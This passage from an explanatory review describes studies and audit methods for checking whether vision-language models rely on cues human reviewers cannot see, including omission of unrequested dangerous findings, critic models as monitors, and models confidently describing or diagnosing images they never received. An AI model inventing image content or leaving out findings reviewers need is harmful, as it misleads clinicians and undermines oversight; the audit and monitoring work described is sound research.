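A model may also omit something because the reviewer asked about something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested models on 64 written descriptions of scans, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all important findings, the models reported the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

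Those scenarios were text, so Shin also tested images. He added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest pictures and asked the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o and its smaller version never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, the models reported it in 79–96% of cases. GPT-4o also reported objects in 36% of pictures that had none added, but the models could still tell pictures with an added object from those without one (d′ of 1.4 to 2.3).

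The models were partly following instructions, since nobody had asked about stars. The omission matters for oversight either way, because a reviewer cannot conclude that a model failed to register a cue just because it didn't mention it. Models also differ in how often they report findings they weren't asked about. In 24 of the text scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding 96% of the time, even when the instructions forbade it to mention anything beyond what was asked. GPT-5 omitted the finding from every usable answer to a narrow request, though many of its answers were empty.

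A second model can act as a critic by checking the first model's reports. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions of 24 scenarios along with GPT-4o mini's reports, all of which had missed the dangerous finding. The critic caught every omission. It also raised false alerts in three of 24 scenarios that had no dangerous finding. That is about 12%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%.

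If only 1% of reports had a serious omission, at most about 7% of such a critic's alerts would be right. The critic also had a written description that stated the finding plainly. A critic that has to find a faint cue in an image could miss it for the same reason the first model did, and so could a model that scores how well an answer matches the image.

### Descriptions of images that models never received

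Models can also describe images they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in model evaluations, most did so 90–100% of the time.

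The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. It named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and its common answers included serious conditions such as a major heart attack and melanoma. A model could therefore report a disease when an image upload fails.

Without images, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of visual understanding. Lucky guesses account for part of that. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions about microscope images correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its usual accuracy. Guessing among five options would give 20%. After subtracting this from both scores, the model still kept 57% of its accuracy without the images.

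Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in the models' reasoning with and without an image, so a fluent description is weak evidence that a model used the image. They claim that neither a correct answer nor a convincing explanation proves that a model used an image, but they do not claim that models never use images.

A model's internal activity may help to identify answers that do not depend on the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave almost the same answer without the image. A simple probe could partly recognise these answers from the model's activity while it had the image. Given two answers about the same picture, the probe picked the mirage-like one 92% of the time for one model and 77% for another. A reviewer would have only one answer at a time, and in that setting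 a similar probe was right only 72% and 61% of the time. The labels are uncertain, because a model might use the image and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

Developers can train models to decline to answer when the image is missing or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training reduced the share of invented answers from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models, though the models also refused to answer questions about some valid images. After training, they no longer answered questions about blank images, and the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right general type. Reviewers may also miss this kind of error, such as a chest X-ray that belongs to another patient, though they can easily spot a blank file.

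## Audits that change the input and watch the output

An auditor can test whether a model depends on a cue that the auditor cannot perceive. The auditor removes or weakens the cue in a copy of the input, runs the model on both versions and compares the answers. If people cannot tell the versions apart, but the model's answers differ more often than random variation would explain, the model is responding to something its reviewers would miss. The test needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on closed models.

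### Making a version people cannot tell from the original

The auditor starts with real inputs and chooses an edit that would weaken or hide the suspected cue. Mild blurring weakens fine patterns, rounding to fewer grey levels removes small steps in brightness, and added noise hides faint detail. The original and edited versions should have the same size and file format, because otherwise the model might react to resizing or compression instead of the edit.

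People then take a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test, in which they see both versions and pick the altered one. Participants should resemble the actual reviewers, use the same screens and practise with feedback. They can compare the two versions, which makes a change easier to spot than it is on the job, where reviewers see only one.

A score near 50% is convincing evidence that people can't see the edit only if it comes from enough choices. If people are right in 510 of 1,000 independent choices, the true rate could still be about 54%, a d′ of 0.13. The edit can also be obvious in a few images without changing the average much. If everyone could spot it in 2% of the images and nobody could in the rest, the overall score would be 51%. A visible-difference predictor can help find those images.

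Kurmukov, Zavolovich and colleagues (2024) ran a looser version of this check in *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation*. Two radiologists compared original CT and MRI slices with compressed versions. They could not tell the originals from images compressed up to fivefold, but were almost always right at 50-fold compression. However, they could answer "undecided", and they compared only 40 pairs at each compression level. In a two-alternative forced-choice test of that size, a score of 50% would be compatible with a true accuracy of up to 63%.

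### Running the original twice

The auditor should run the model twice on each original input and once on the altered version, because many models give different answers to identical inputs. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o mini's runs produced distinct text even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. Different wording does not always mean a different verdict, so the auditor has to measure how often the verdict itself changes between the two runs on the original. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that repeated runs barely alter the probability of a word when it is close to 0 or 1, but alter it significantly when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline answers are therefore the most likely to change by chance.

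A high rate of changed answers is hard to interpret without knowing how often answers change between runs on the same input. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models science questions with 15 lighter or darker versions of each picture. At least one version changed the answer to 9.6% of the questions for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures include any ordinary variation between runs. If each run had a 0.7% chance of changing GPT-5.5's answer at random, or a 1.6% chance for Claude, 15 runs would produce about the same totals even if brightness had no effect.

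Random variation is a much less likely explanation for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose answers changed on 47.6% of the questions. Jung and colleagues ran their open models with repeatable output, and repeating one complete experiment reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. Their edit would still fail the first part of a substitution test, because it made pictures roughly 37–57% brighter or 27–36% darker, and people would probably notice the change when comparing the two versions.

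### Counting the changes

Suppose an auditor tests 300 independent inputs and no answer changes. If the true rate of change were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit changes the hidden cue in 300 inputs and the output never changes, the 95% upper bound on how often the cue affects the output is about 1%. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a drug does not cause the suspected harm. A model that makes 100,000 decisions a month could pass this audit even if the hidden cue changes as many as 1,000 of them.

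*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 images came from one type of camera, the bound for that type is about 10%. The inputs must also be independent, so 300 frames from one video are closer to one case than to 300.

If some answers do change, the auditor compares the edit with the rerun. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 40 answers change on the rerun and 70 change with the edit. If 25 images are in both groups, 15 changed only on the rerun and 45 changed only with the edit. If the edit had no effect, these 60 images would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 audits. The edit changed the answers for about 3 percentage points more of the images than the rerun did, with a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 4.5 points.

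Comparing a model's scores before and after an edit can reveal changes that comparing its verdicts would miss. Suppose an edit lowers every score by 0.05 standard deviations, and the model flags the top 5% of cases. Only about 0.5% of the verdicts would change, so an audit that compared verdicts on 300 cases would have a one in five chance of finding no changes, even though every score had moved. Scores can also miss changes inside the model. In the smallest model that Wani and colleagues tested, adding text to an image could shift the internal features almost as far as replacing the image would, without changing the answer.

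A model that always gives the same output for the same input has a rerun rate of zero, so a better baseline is the variation that camera noise would cause. *Statistical distortion of supervised learning predictions in optical microscopy* describes such a test on programs that measure cells. Rounding the images from 16 to 8 bits and compressing them tenfold as JPEGs changed some measurements by up to 15%, more than ten times the standard deviation expected from noise alone. Another method, which also compresses images up to tenfold, added no more variation than the noise did.

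If editing the input changes the output, the auditor knows that the edit had an effect but not which cue the model responded to. A control edit that changes the pixels by the same amount at a different spatial frequency can help narrow it down. If the output stays the same, that result applies only to the kind of edit tested. Mild blurring, for example, hardly affects a slight shift in brightness across half the picture, so a model could give the same output after blurring and still depend on that shift.

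### Giving the model only what reviewers can see

A developer can try to keep hidden cues from reaching the model instead of testing for them. The simplest way is to give the model the same reduced image the reviewer sees on screen. A more precise way is to filter each image according to human contrast sensitivity.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested this second approach by blurring the input to an image classifier built on OpenCLIP, without retraining it. The images included many distorted photographs that people had classified after seeing them for 200 milliseconds. The blur that worked best was close to human contrast sensitivity at that viewing time. Error consistency measures how much two observers' mistakes fall on the same images, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

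| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 78% |
| Model with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| Model with blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring made the model's mistakes more like people's but lowered its accuracy by six percentage points. Wolff and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a model that outperforms people must use features that people do not. Reviewers who have more than 200 milliseconds to look can see finer detail, so a filter matched to them could be milder and would probably reduce accuracy less.

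Filtering cannot remove every invisible cue. In the earlier example, a square of 64 by 64 pixels was brighter by a quarter of a grey level, and the ideal observer had a d′ of 4. Blurring would leave most of the square intact, and rounding the picture to 64 grey levels would reduce d′ only to about 3.8. Reducing it to the reviewer's assumed 0.4 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 40 grey levels, which would ruin the picture. A broad cue can therefore be invisible to people and still survive any edit they would not notice. To remove it, the developer has to know which specific correction to make, such as giving every picture the same average brightness.

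### What the restriction costs

Studies of compression and resolution give a rough idea of how much accuracy models lose from such edits, although most did not match the edits to the limits of human vision. Programs that outline large structures lose little. Kurmukov and colleagues trained networks to outline abdominal organs and measured the overlap with the correct outlines, where 1 is perfect. The average overlap was 0.87 for uncompressed scans and for scans compressed up to ten times, 0.86 at 20 times and 0.80 at 50. The radiologists saw no difference at five times compression, and the average overlap had not fallen at that level.

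Chest X-ray classifiers also gained little from resolutions above 512 × 512 pixels. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, doubling the width and height to 1,024 pixels helped significantly in only two of 15 comparisons, by at most one percentage point of AUC.

Small or faint signs of disease are more easily lost when the input is restricted. *Deep convolutional network-based chest radiographs screening model for pneumoconiosis* describes a program that screens for a lung disease caused by dust. With images of 512 by 512 pixels, it was 95% accurate using the original medical files and 89% accurate using JPEGs. *Convolutional Networks and Transformers for Mammography Classification* reports that low resolution hurt the classification of calcium specks in mammograms much more than that of larger masses. A restriction that barely lowers average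 accuracy can therefore lower it greatly for one type of disease.

### When the hidden detail is useful

A signal that radiologists cannot see may still be a real sign of illness, so removing it could lead to missed diagnoses. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) compared ten radiologists with neural networks on 720 breast-screening exams, blurred to different degrees. Blurring made both groups worse on calcium specks but only the networks worse on soft-tissue lesions such as masses, so for those lesions the networks had been using fine detail that the radiologists ignored.

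The radiologists could probably see most of this blur, but their judgements of soft tissue did not depend on the detail it removed. The published version of *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* cites earlier work in which radiologists noticed blur of 0.4 mm or more, and five of the eight blur levels tested were at least that strong.

Makino and colleagues consider the fine detail that the networks use in soft tissue to be spurious. When they trained networks on blurred images, blurring no longer reduced the networks' ability to separate cancers from other soft tissue cases, so removing the detail might do little harm there. For calcium specks, the researchers could not tell whether the extra detail was spurious or a new sign of disease.

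Other evidence suggests that some fine detail is valuable. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) used four filters to remove the coarse patterns from mammograms, then showed the filtered images to 34 expert radiologists. Some of the images came from women who had no visible lesion at the time but developed cancer two to three years later. With two of the filters, the radiologists got better at recognising these images as abnormal. The improvement did not increase steadily with filter strength, so the result needs repeating. If it is replicated, hospitals could show radiologists the fine detail instead of hiding it from the model.

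Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. A model restricted to visible detail finds 48 of the cancers, and an unrestricted one finds three more. But if the hidden detail came from the scanner, the unrestricted model might find only 42 at a hospital with different equipment. Since knowing whether people can see the detail isn't enough to choose between the models, the hospital has to compare both models' results with patients' later diagnoses, ideally on its own scanners. It could also run both and have a radiologist recheck the cases where they disagree.

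### Model judges and edits they miss

A model that ignored its images would pass every substitution test, because its answers would never change. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) discusses the related problem that tests looking only for unchanged answers miss errors a model makes consistently. Auditors therefore also use edits that should change the answer.

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines this kind of audit for model judges, which are models that rate other models' answers. Suppose a chart shows a bar at 40, and a written answer claims that it is 60. A judge that reads the chart should reject the answer. If the auditor then redraws the bar at 60 and asks again, the judge should accept the same answer.

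Their Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus the share that change when the auditor merely saves the image again without altering its content:

$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

A judge scores 0 if it ignores the image or if it cannot perceive the edit, even if it reads unedited images well. To tell these cases apart, Khanbayov and Kurban also measure grounded-error detection (GEDR), which is how often the judge rates a correct answer above a false one when shown the unedited image.

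VGS is normally no higher than GEDR because the two depend on different readings. Let π₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and π₂ the share of edited images. Under the study's assumptions, GEDR equals π₁, and Δflip equals π₂. The difference is then

$$\text{GEDR} - \text{VGS} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2) + \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

Since Δnull cannot be negative, VGS can exceed GEDR only if the edit makes the detail easier to read.

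Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets. These are the averages:

| Judge | VGS | GEDR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |

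VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The exception came from a dataset with only 16 cases. In six combinations, VGS was below 0.20 even though GEDR was above 0.5, the most a judge using only the text should reach. An auditor who relied on VGS alone would have wrongly concluded that these judges ignored the image.

The most extreme case was Llama 3.2 Vision on 22 questions about maps, where VGS was 0.00 and GEDR was 1.00. The judge preferred the correct answer every time, but its verdict never changed after an edit. This was mainly a scoring problem, because the edit lowered the judge's average raw score from 8.2 to 6.5 but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off between accepting and rejecting. The verdicts did not change even when the image was blank. By the rule for zero events, 22 cases with no changed verdicts are compatible with a true rate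 of changed verdicts as high as 13% and a true GEDR as low as 0.87.

The equation depends on the strong assumptions that the judge bases its verdict on one visual detail, that the text does not reveal which answer is false, and that the judge never misreads the original image as showing exactly the false value. The last assumption fails in two of the four datasets, where the detail has only two possible values. Two datasets had about 100 cases each, and the others had 16 and 22. Eight of the nine judges are older models, and nobody ran any condition twice to measure ordinary variation between runs.

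The evidence that imperceptible edits cause the gap is also incomplete. Khanbayov and Kurban expected larger changes to the bars to raise VGS, but they did not for three of the four judges tested. The ordering passed a stricter check, in which Khanbayov and Kurban predicted it in writing for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing that judge. It held on all four datasets.

### Checking the edit on the observer being tested

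Khanbayov and Kurban also had to discard a fifth dataset, in which they had recoloured objects in photographs, because people accepted only 70 of 100 edits as valid. In 16 of the 30 failures, the new colour was not noticeable. If they had kept those images, they would have faulted the judges for missing changes that people missed too.

In a substitution test, the edit has to be too weak for people to notice but strong enough for the model to detect. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, people detected much smaller changes in contrast than GPT-4o did. A contrast edit just below the human threshold might therefore be too weak to change GPT-4o's answers, and the auditor would learn little about whether the model relies on contrast.

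If an edit doesn't change the model's answers, the auditor can repeat the test with stronger versions of the edit until the answers change, then report that strength alongside the strength at which people begin to notice the edit. An auditor with access to the model's features can also use a probe to check whether the original edit reached the model.
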